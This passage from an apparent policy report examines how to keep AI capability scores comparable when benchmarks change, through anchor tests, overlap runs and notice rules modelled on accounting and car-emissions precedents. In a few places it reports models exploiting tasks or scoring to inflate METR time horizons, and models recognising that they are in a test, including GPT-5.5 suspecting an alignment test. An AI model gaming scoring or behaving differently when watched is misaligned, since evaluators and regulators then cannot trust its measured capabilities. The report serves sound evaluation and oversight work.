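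| Harness and computing limit | Standard, 20,000 tokens | Standard, 20,000 tokens |
| Score, with 95% margin of error | 62% ± 7 | 55% ± 9 |
| Human experts' score | 50% | 38% |

Both forms are complete, and the developer kept the test conditions the same. A reader still can't tell which model is better at biology, because Model B's lower score may only mean that its test was harder.

Model A beat the experts by 12 points and model B beat them by 17, but comparing these leads assumes that a lead over experts means the same thing on both tests. Experts may find planning an experiment difficult because it takes a long time, which is no obstacle for a model. The two tests may also have used different experts with different training.

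Reed and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when they added expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the others. However, Reed and colleagues point out that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, so the comparison on that test favoured the model.

### How a format helps to find and measure a break

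A common format lets readers find a break in series quickly. They can compare two forms field by field and see whether the test, the number of questions or the computing limit changed. Software could do the same for hundreds of models. Without a common format, readers have to search two long documents for each detail, and if one document omits it, they cannot tell whether it changed.

A format can also help readers estimate the size of a break if it includes results under several conditions, as STREAM does. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fictional model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. Suppose the developer then tests its next model only in the more generous set-up and reports a score of 66%. A reader who knew only the first model's standard score would see a gain of 18.7 points.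 But 16.4 of those points can come from the set-up, which leaves a gain of 2.3 points, well within the margin of error.

This method works only when the test stays the same and the developer has tried the relevant conditions. If the test changes, someone has to run at least one model on both versions, and the result for that model may not apply to another, especially when one of the tests is close to saturation. On the harder virology test, o3 scored 15 points lower than on the easier one, and o1 scored 24 points lower. Part of the difference may come from small changes in the questions, but a reader who used o3's drop to convert o1's score would have predicted 44% instead of 35%.

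The formats also cover only some of the evidence that developers now rely on. STREAM's first version covers question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to hacking would be fairly easy, and they offer preliminary advice on uplift studies. But no reporting format can make it possible to repeat trials such as Astra's supervised attacks on real software.

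### Official reporting formats

The G7 countries have a reporting framework under the Hiroshima Process, their joint initiative on advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, launched the framework in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers. Repeated answers can show how a company's practices have changed, but they mainly describe the company and do not provide a series of scores for its models.

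Government testing bodies have started to agree on common practices. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. UK AISI, the British member, expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluations more comparable. It also reports that participants in the network's discussions had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, because evaluators run a wide range of tests.

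*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes minimum disclosures that would let others judge the limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. In the United States, CAISI drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests and invited comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. This draft could become more important if Congress gives CAISI a larger role in testing, because CAISI could then base its own reports on it.

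Neither the EU Code nor the laws in California, New York and Illinois require STREAM, EvalCards or Evaluation Cards. The Code came out a month before STREAM, but its Model Report covers much of the same information. A company could therefore use one STREAM form for both its public card and its report to the AI Office. STREAM could gain legal force if a developer committed to it in its California framework, or if New York's new office managed to require a similar form by rule.

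A regulator that adopted STREAM would need to add two fields to make it useful for comparisons over time. One would give the previous model's score on the same test under the same conditions, and the other would list any tests the developer had dropped since its last report. Listing the dropped tests would take a developer a few minutes, but providing the earlier score could require running the previous model again.

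## Anchor tests that every new model would have to take

Even with a form that lists dropped tests and earlier scores, a developer could change every test with every release. Anchor tests would prevent this because each new model would take them unchanged, alongside any newer and harder tests its developer chose.

An overlap run makes the same kind of connection by giving an older model the new test. Exam boards have long used both methods to compare this year's candidates with last year's. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the idea to AI. If the same models answer two sets of questions, their results show how much harder one set is than the other.

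### The nearest proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed a law that would make every new frontier model take the same unchanged tests. The closest ideas are recommendations to researchers in Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), which audits the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress. Costa concludes that anyone who revises a benchmark needs "designed anchor panels", meaning models or questions that the old and new versions share. These should cover the whole range of earlier scores and several families of models. Costa also suggests retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

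*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims and assess their systems against relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification. Two audits at the same level should be similarly rigorous, but they could use different tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "relative capability assessments" as a common type of assessment. In these, a developer compares a new model with earlier ones to judge its relative risk. Like comparison with the EU's safe reference model, this requires results from the same test for both models, but the developer can use a different test for the next comparison.

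A law could require developers to run the current anchor tests and let a technical body choose and replace them, so that the rules don't soon become obsolete. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also notes the problem of rules becoming obsolete.

### Equal gains that look unequal

A simple formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows what an anchor test and an overlap run can each reveal. It belongs to a family of models that *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses to choose questions for repeated testing. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

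log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero and the model gets half the questions right. Suppose a developer releases models A, B and C, whose abilities are 1, 3 and 5.

| Model | Ability | Score on old test (difficulty 0) | Score on new test (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 5% |
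| B | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 73% |

Ability rises by 2 each time, but the score on the old test rises by 22 points from A to B and by only 4 from B to C. If the test has 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for the second gain is also about 4 points, so a reader could not rule out that C is no better than B. An anchor test this close to its maximum score would extend the series of comparable scores but provide little information about the newest model.

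If the developer retires the old test after B and gives C only the new one, the published scores are 73%, 95% and 73%, and C appears to have fallen back to A's level. An overlap run, in which B also takes the new test, corrects this. B scores 27%, a log-odds of about −1, and C's 73% is about +1, so the gain from B to C is about 2. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that gain is about ±0.6, compared with roughly ±2.6 for the same gain on the old test.

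The overlap run also connects the two scales. B's log-odds are 3 on the old test and −1 on the new one, so the new test is harder by 4 log-odds units. A reader can then work out that A would have scored about 5% on the new test and C about 99% on the old one, although neither model took that test.

B is the right model for the overlap run because A would answer only about five of the new questions correctly, so a couple of lucky guesses would noticeably change the result. But B is close to the ceiling of the old test, so the estimated difference in difficulty has a margin of about ±1. The developer could have made a more reliable link by introducing a test of difficulty 2 earlier, when B would have scored 73% on it and A 27%.

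However, the two gains are equal only on this scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A gain of 2 might make a useless assistant slightly useful to an attacker, or make a useful one decisive. This objection is strong against claims about how fast danger is growing, but much weaker against the finding that C is better than B at the same tasks.

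### Linking benchmarks from existing scores

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to build a long series without rerunning any models. They collected 1,324 existing scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that would exist if every model had taken every test.

Their formula resembles the Rasch model but applies to whole benchmarks:

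score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a probability. The slope allows for the fact that some benchmarks contain tasks of similar difficulty, so that scores rise steeply once models reach that level, while others contain a wide mixture. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because models that have taken many tests are what connects the scales.

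The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They call WinoGrande an anchor, but it only sets the scale's zero and unit, and new models do not have to take it. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

The estimates for individual models were fairly stable. When Ho and colleagues added scores from before 2023, GPT-4 moved from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61. But the yearly rate of improvement fell to 0.42 because the longer period included slower years. In 100 trials that each left out some benchmarks at random, the rate was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64.

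The method assumes that a single number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The scale is an especially poor guide to hacking because only one of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, tests it, and most Cybench scores were low.

The method also treats scores from different set-ups as comparable. Many of the results came from outside sources that used different harnesses, and where a model had several scores, Ho and colleagues took the highest, so a better harness can look like a better model. The data also cannot show how hard a new benchmark is if nearly every model fails it, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones.

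Regulators should be especially careful about using such a series to detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average. A second series can provide a check. Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index uses the same approach, finds that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. METR's separate measure also shows progress speeding up, but by 40% and in October 2024.

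Anthropic also uses a version of the method. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, the company introduced its version in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and combined internal benchmarks with external ones. All such indices work only if developers and outside testers happen to run some of the same tests on successive models. A few compulsory anchor tests would guarantee that overlap, including in hacking and biology, where public data are scarcest.

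### METR's revision of its time horizons

METR reran older models when it changed its test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures.

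In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series, and some of the results changed substantially.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
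|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates were generally within the old, wide margins of error, but progress looked faster because older models' estimates fell and newer models' rose. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 34 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the old version and 89 times on the new one. A reader who had only GPT-4's old figure and Opus 4.5's new one would have calculated a ratio of 38. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

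METR had changed the tasks and the software at once, so it used overlap runs to separate the effects. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new software, Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both sets of software, and o3's time horizon was almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation, and that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

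Some readers treated the revision as news about AI, although the old version already showed a doubling every 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that models were now improving tenfold a year, and said the most relevant news was how much faster METR's estimates of progress had become. Much of the difference between that rate and METR's familiar doubling time of seven months came from looking at a shorter and more recent period.

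METR's results also show why one overlap run may not be enough. Costa compared the old and new time horizons of seven models on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If one model's time horizon is twice another's in the old version, it is about 2.3 times as long in the new one, so no single conversion factor can turn old results into new ones. Estimating a slope takes at least two models, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31. The worked example needed only B because both tests had the same slope by assumption.

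This is a good argument for running several older models on a new test and for keeping the old results available. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers the old version, which covers models up to November 2025, alongside the new one.

### Fixed conditions and the strongest elicitation

An anchor test raises the same issue that OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about over ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a separate set-up for each of the two kinds of claim involved. In a controlled comparison, evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. To measure capability under strong elicitation, they use the best credible set-up for each system, including the tools and computing budget that a capable user would have.

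The playbook cites simulated network attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. Results from an anchor test fixed at 10 million tokens would remain comparable from year to year but would increasingly understate what an attacker could do.

A fixed harness may also hide part of the change between models. Suppose an old model scores 30% with last year's harness and 40% with this year's, while its successor scores 35% and 70%. The successor leads by 5 points with the old harness and 30 with the new one, because it is much better at using the new tools.

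The best answer is to report both results for the new model, as ARC Prize now does, and to rerun the old model when the harness changes. OpenAI cites METR as an example of an appropriately fixed set-up, partly because METR reported its move to Inspect and re-evaluated models afterwards. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. That would give a useful common minimum, but a rule on anchor tests would have to specify the version of Codex, since the agent changes too.

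The conditions include the grader, whether a person or a program. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that switching to an AI grader from a different model family raised scores by about 11.5 points but did not change the ranking. Its remedy is to freeze the grader along with the benchmark. A developer may eventually withdraw a commercial model, so automatic checks or an open-weight grader would be safer for an anchor test meant to last for years.

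### Leaks, training and models that recognise tests

The longer a test stays in use, the more likely its questions are to leak into training data. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. An anchor test can't be newly written for every model, but an independent tester could keep it secret. Each run would still expose the questions to the developer's servers, unless the developer agreed not to keep them or let the tester run the model elsewhere.

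The tester could also replace a tenth of the questions each year, after running the new ones on existing models to measure their difficulty. If the next model did much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, a leak would be the likely reason. The test would no longer be completely fixed, but most of it would stay the same from one year to the next.

Developers might train their models to do well on a compulsory test. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with benchmarks that they had not. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but no law depended on those scores, and a developer may prefer a low score on a hacking test. Testers would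 therefore need private tests to compare with the anchor.

An unchanged test also keeps its flaws, and stronger models are better at finding them. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon METR first estimated at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from exploiting the tasks or the scoring. Testers can repair a flaw and rerun an earlier model, or leave the test unchanged and report the score with and without the suspect successes.

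Some models recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this increasingly affects tests for deception and loss of control. A test used for years is probably easier to recognise than a new one. For GPT-5.5, Apollo set up a test in which the model understood that high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test.

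Apollo proposes giving evaluators deeper access to the model, beyond its answers. For an anchor test, evaluators could also report how often each model appeared to recognise the test. If that share rose from 5% to 50% between two models, readers would have reason to doubt a drop in bad behaviour. This approach is less reliable when a model's written reasoning doesn't show that it recognised the test.

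### Saturation, cost and missing models

Even METR's enlarged set of tasks soon became too easy. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates this uncertain also depend on how the data are analyzed. That month, METR (2026) wrote that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

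In November METR updated the measure again with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A test like that cannot distinguish today's models from one another, but later models have plenty of room to improve on it.

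Every anchor test will eventually become saturated, so a workable rule would need a chain of tests, with each new one introduced before that happens to the old one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a more continuous method, which starts with a fixed set of questions of known difficulty. If a model's ability falls outside their range, the method generates new questions near the limit of what the model can handle and places them on the same scale.

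More detailed analysis can also keep a test useful a little longer. On one safety test in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but a safety scale estimated from results on individual questions still separated them widely. Part of that separation comes from the scale itself, since scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 units apart in log-odds.

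Rerunning every test on each new model is expensive. METR warns that limited capacity may cause it to skip some releases. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran each model about eight times per task, which for 228 tasks would be more than 1,800 runs per model. An anchor test can be much smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* studies how to use past results to choose a representative set of questions for later runs. A smaller set has a wider margin of error, but it can still reveal a large jump in capability, which is what regulators most need to know about.

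Some older models are no longer available, which METR gave as one reason for re-estimating only 14 of 33 models. Others, such as GPT-3, would have needed substantial changes to the testing software, or had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran two models on the new tasks shortly before their developer withdrew them. It kept the original estimates for the oldest models and joined them to the new series.

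Costa's panel of open-weight models would avoid this problem, because anyone can keep copies and run them on each new test. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon, so the panel's time horizons would all have to be measured for the first time. The best open-weight models are usually behind the best closed ones. These models could link the easier parts of a new test to an old one, but someone would still have to run the leading closed model on the hardest tasks before its developer withdrew it.

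## Notice when a test is retired, with precedents from accounting and car emissions

Even a good anchor test eventually stops being useful, and developers replace their other tests much more often. A duty of notice would still let developers replace tests but would make them tell readers what had changed. The EU Code's changelog and SB 53's 30-day justification do this only in some cases.

A full notice would have six parts: the test being dropped, the reason, the last scores, the replacement, results from running both tests on the same models, and advance warning. A developer replacing a saturated test of laboratory knowledge might report that its old and new models scored 95% and 97% on that test, and 40% and 73% on the harder replacement. It might also say that it will run both tests on one more model before dropping the old test. The developer could name the tests and give the reason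 in a few sentences, but would need extra test runs to get the scores.

### Proposals and practice in AI

Few people have proposed such a duty. The closest proposal is in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), which says that anyone who retires a benchmark should publish a report and notify its main users. The paper lists seven possible grounds for retiring one, including saturation, leaked questions, outdated tasks and wrong answer keys. On the last point, it cites a review of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions examined.

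The benchmark's creators would normally write the report. If they refused or ran out of money, a government body or industry panel could retire the benchmark, and the creators could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired safety benchmarks and set a deadline for developers to update their model cards.

The best-known case of a developer publicly retiring a test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by filtering an older benchmark, and used it to track models' ability to act autonomously (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

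OpenAI gave two reasons. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve without such knowledge.

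The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that share applies only to the audited problems. It equals 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the test may have been much closer to saturation than it looked.

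| Part of the notice | Framework of San Joaquin and colleagues | OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Test dropped | Yes, with its version | Yes |
| Reason | Yes, with evidence | Yes, with an audit |
| Last scores | No, but guidance on how to read past results | Best scores of the last six months, 74.9% to 80.9% |
| Replacement | Yes, if one exists | SWE-bench Pro |
| Overlap run | No | No model's scores on both tests |
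| Period of warning | Yes, three and six months in two sample reports | None |

Neither includes an overlap run. San Joaquin and colleagues assume that evaluators can immediately run the replacement on every model tested on the old benchmark, but often they can't. They also want regulators to discourage the use of retired benchmarks, and suggest keeping models off the market if developers tested them on one. A law based on this proposal would need an exception for overlap runs, which require the old test.

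The proposal also covers benchmarks that nobody should use any more. When OpenAI left CVE-Bench out of its card for GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark remained available to everyone else, and its creators had no reason to publish anything. A rule requiring developers to give notice would have to apply to each company's own list of tests. OpenAI has shown that this is feasible. Its notice for the two biology tests it retired with Astra contained the first five parts, including GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the replacements.

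Independent evaluators can also give notice when test conditions change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed" and reports that Epoch significantly upgraded its test software in February 2026. Readers who see Epoch's scores jump around that date then know to look for a cause other than the models.

### The accounting rule

Investors face a similar problem, because a company's profit can rise when business improves or when the company changes how it calculates profit. Companies in many countries use standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which deals with this problem in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8).

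IAS 8 has separate rules for accounting policies and accounting estimates. A policy is a principle or method for preparing the accounts, such as valuing rented-out buildings at original cost or at current market value. A company may change a policy only if a standard requires it or the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. It must then restate the earlier figures it presents as if it had always used the new policy. If the change was voluntary, the company must also explain why the new policy is better and give the adjustment for each affected line.

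Suppose a company lists its buildings at their cost of €10 million, then switches to market value, which is €15 million. Without a restatement, the company would appear to have gained €5 million in one year. If the buildings were worth €14 million a year earlier, the restated accounts would show €14 million followed by €15 million, a real gain of €1 million. The board chose this rule because restated figures are comparable with current ones and most useful for analysing trends, according to its reasons as reproduced by New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB.

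An estimate is an amount that the company cannot observe directly. Suppose it buys a machine for €1 million, expects it to last ten years and records a cost of €100,000 a year. After five years it learns that the machine will last only two more, so it spreads the remaining €500,000 over those two years. The yearly cost rises to €250,000, but the company does not revise the earlier years, because a changed estimate applies only from then on. The company must still disclose the nature of the change and its amount, in this case €150,000 a year.

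A company need not restate earlier figures if doing so is impracticable, for example because it never collected the necessary data and cannot recreate them. In that case, it must restate them as far back as it can and explain why it could not go further. IAS 8 also requires a company to give early warning when the IASB has issued a new standard that is not yet in force and the company has not applied it. The company must disclose this, along with what it knows about the likely effect on its accounts.

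The changes due in 2027 leave these rules intact. IASB's *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (2026) explains that a new presentation standard, IFRS 18, replaces IAS 1, and that the board moved some of IAS 1's general requirements into IAS 8, which it renamed. According to the text on Better Regulation, IFRS 18 applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. Companies must apply it retrospectively and publish a reconciliation for the year before the switch. The reconciliation serves much the same purpose as an overlap run, since it connects the old and new presentations of a single year.

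### Is a new AI test a new policy or a new estimate?

A developer could reasonably argue that a new test is only a new way of making an estimate. The developer is still judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and IAS 8 treats a change of measurement technique as a change in estimate. It treats doubtful cases the same way. On this view, the developer would report the new score and leave the old ones unchanged.

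But accounting estimates are all sums of money, and each new estimate starts from the old balance, as with the €500,000 left on the machine. A score of 73% on one test is not connected in this way to a score of 95% on another. The IASB requires consistent policies because investors need to identify trends, and replacing a test breaks the trend. Replacing a test is therefore closer to a change of policy than of estimate, and the equivalent of restating last year's accounts is to run last year's model on the new test.

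Smaller changes to a test fit other parts of IAS 8. A revised grader resembles a changed estimate, but the developer would still have to disclose the amount of the effect. Saying that a new scoring rule raised scores slightly, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench, would not be enough without a figure. A faulty answer key resembles an accounting error, which a company must correct in its earlier figures if the error is material. A first test for a new kind of risk needs no restatement, just as adopting an accounting policy for a new kind of transaction does not count as changing an old policy.

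### The change of car-emissions test

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each carmaker's new cars, so when it replaced the laboratory test it also had to convert the limits. The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), dated from the 1970s. By 2017, cars on the road emitted almost 40% more CO2 than their official figures, according to Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023) in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a longer test with more varied driving, replaced the NEDC from 1 September 2017 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017).

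From 2017 to 2020, the certificates of newly registered cars gave both a WLTP and an NEDC value. Carmakers did not have to run every test twice, because a simulation tool called CO2MPAS could use data from the WLTP test to check the NEDC value. The limits stayed on the NEDC scale through 2020 and moved to the WLTP scale in 2021. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, a blog post from a German research institute, gives the formula for converting them:

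2021 WLTP target = 2020 NEDC target × (average WLTP emissions in 2020 / average NEDC emissions in 2020).

If a carmaker's 2020 cars averaged 100 grams per kilometre on the NEDC and 120 on the WLTP, a target of 95 became 114. The EU wanted the new limit to be about as hard to meet as the old one. It calculated the ratio between the two test results separately for each carmaker or group of carmakers, which was wise because the ratios varied. Suarez and colleagues found that Toyota's cars measured 22% higher on the WLTP than on the NEDC, while Rolls-Royce's measured slightly lower.

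### Inflated values

The formula rewarded carmakers for high WLTP values in 2020. A higher value meant a looser limit in 2021, and the EU planned to define the limits for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from the 2021 level. Carmakers could also declare a higher value than they had measured. Oeko-Institut notes that the rules prevented them from declaring too low a value but set no upper limit, because carmakers had previously had no reason to declare too high a value. CO2MPAS worked from the measured data, so an inflated WLTP declaration didn't raise the NEDC value that still determined whether the carmaker met its 2020 limit.

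In July 2018, two EU commissioners warned in a letter that manufacturers might be using the transition to WLTP testing to inflate their CO2 values (Autovista24, *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing*, 2018). The JRC had examined 114 data sets and found that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones (BVRLA, *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*). Under the NEDC, carmakers had typically declared about 4% less than the measured value.

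The JRC also found some evidence that carmakers had prepared test cars to emit more. *Documents reveal*, by Transport & Environment, the campaign group that obtained the Commission's papers, reports that they had switched off the function that stops the engine when the car stands still, altered the gear changes and started with depleted batteries. In the group's example, a car that truly emitted 100 grams would have a baseline of about 110 if preparation added 5% and the declaration another 4.5%. A 15% cut would then give a limit of 93.5 grams, only 6.5% below the true starting point.

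The carmakers' association, ACEA, replied that inflating CO2 values was not an industry-wide problem and would be self-defeating, because most member states tax cars by their CO2 emissions and a higher figure makes a car less attractive. Transport & Environment took the same point as a sign of possible collusion, since a carmaker that inflated its values alone would lose customers. Oeko-Institut expected most carmakers to inflate their values without any agreement, because those that did not would face stricter limits than their competitors.

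The figures for 2020 fit Oeko-Institut's prediction fairly well. Suarez and colleagues compared declared and measured values for cars registered that year and found that the declared values were 4.8% higher on average. The excess was below 2% for Hyundai and Kia and above 6% for Seat. Some of the excess is legitimate, because carmakers leave a margin so that production cars do not fail later checks. But tax considerations evidently did not stop carmakers from inflating the declared values.

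By then the EU had protected most of the later limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043*, adopted in December 2018, required carmakers to run both tests under comparable conditions, in the same driving mode and with the same fuel-saving technology switched on. If the authorities could not confirm this for an existing model that would still be on sale in 2020, the carmaker generally had to test it again. Carmakers also had to report the measured value for every car registered in 2020. If they missed the deadline, the Commission would normally use the measured value of the lowest-emission version in the same family of cars, which would lower the baseline.

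The EU then based the 2025 and 2030 limits on the measured values, which gave a baseline of 110.1 grams and a 2025 limit of 93.6. With the declared values, the baseline would have been about 115 and the limit about 98, by a rough calculation from the average ratios. The correction came too late for the 2021 to 2024 limits, which still rested on the declared values. Such a baseline can last a long time. A 2026 paper from the Council of the EU still derives the 2030 limit for cars from the figure of 110.1.

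### Who sets the new baseline for an AI test

A developer has a similar reason to influence a new baseline if its later duties depend on the result. For example, a developer that wants to keep the EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models would benefit from drawing out the older model's full ability on a new test and making less effort with the newer model. A legal limit on the growth of capabilities would create the same incentive. Marketing creates the opposite incentive, because a low score for the old model makes the new one look like a greater advance.

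The rule for AI could draw on the EU's corrections. Both models should take the new test under the same conditions, and someone other than the developer should confirm this. The developer should keep the full results so that a regulator can check the published scores against them, as the JRC did with the cars. A missing score should count against the developer, which could, for instance, lose the exemption for similarly safe models. The developer should also set any new threshold of concern before it sees the scores, so that it can't place the threshold just above its latest model's score.

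It is better to adopt these rules before much depends on the scores. The EU noticed the inflated values less than a year after the WLTP came into force but still could not protect the first four years of limits from them.

### Records, models and the pace of change

A company can restate its accounts because it has kept the records. Even the carmakers' records were incomplete. Suarez and colleagues found no measured values for 389,045 of about 11.7 million cars. They recovered slightly under half of the missing values from a database of approval tests and dropped the cars that still had none.

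AI developers that have saved a model's answers can also restate some results, either by marking the answers again with a corrected grader or by recalculating the score without faulty questions. If the 322 questions in OpenAI's current virology test all come from the earlier set of 350, OpenAI could work out its older models' scores on those 322 without running the models again. But a developer cannot tell from saved answers how a model would have done on new questions. To find out, it needs the model itself, which may no longer be available, as METR found with some older models.

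The developer should therefore do the overlap run when it introduces the new test, while the previous model is usually still in service. An exception like the one in IAS 8 would be reasonable for older models, if the developer explains why it could not run them. But the exception shouldn't cover a developer that deleted a model after deciding to change the test, because it would have created the obstacle itself.

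An overlap run also differs slightly from a restatement. IAS 8 requires a company to restate last year's figures using only what it could have known at the time. An AI developer that tests last year's model with this year's harness measures what the model can do now, which may be more than anyone could have gotten it to do at release. This is the right comparison for judging the new model, but it would be unfair to treat the higher score as proof that the developer misreported the original score.

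The greatest difference from the car test is that AI benchmarks are retired much sooner. The NEDC lasted about four decades, and the EU took more than three years to replace it. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified for 18 months, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks that major developers use, observes that many quickly become saturated. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release three flagship models during a six-month warning period, and if the test was faulty, readers would receive three more sets of misleading scores.

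A notice period counted in models would suit AI better. A developer would run the old and new tests together on one model and could then drop the old test. If the developer found that the old test had a serious fault or had leaked, it could stop relying on that test at once, as long as it gave notice the same day and still ran the previous model on the new test.

Frequent changes also make the long-term record less certain, even if every notice is complete. The EU had to connect two scales only once. A developer that replaced a test with each of ten releases would need ten connections, each with its own margin of error. If the errors were independent and about equal, the margin for the whole series would be about three times (√10) that of a single connection. An anchor test that lasted five releases would reduce the connections to two and the margin to about 1.4 times that of a single connection.
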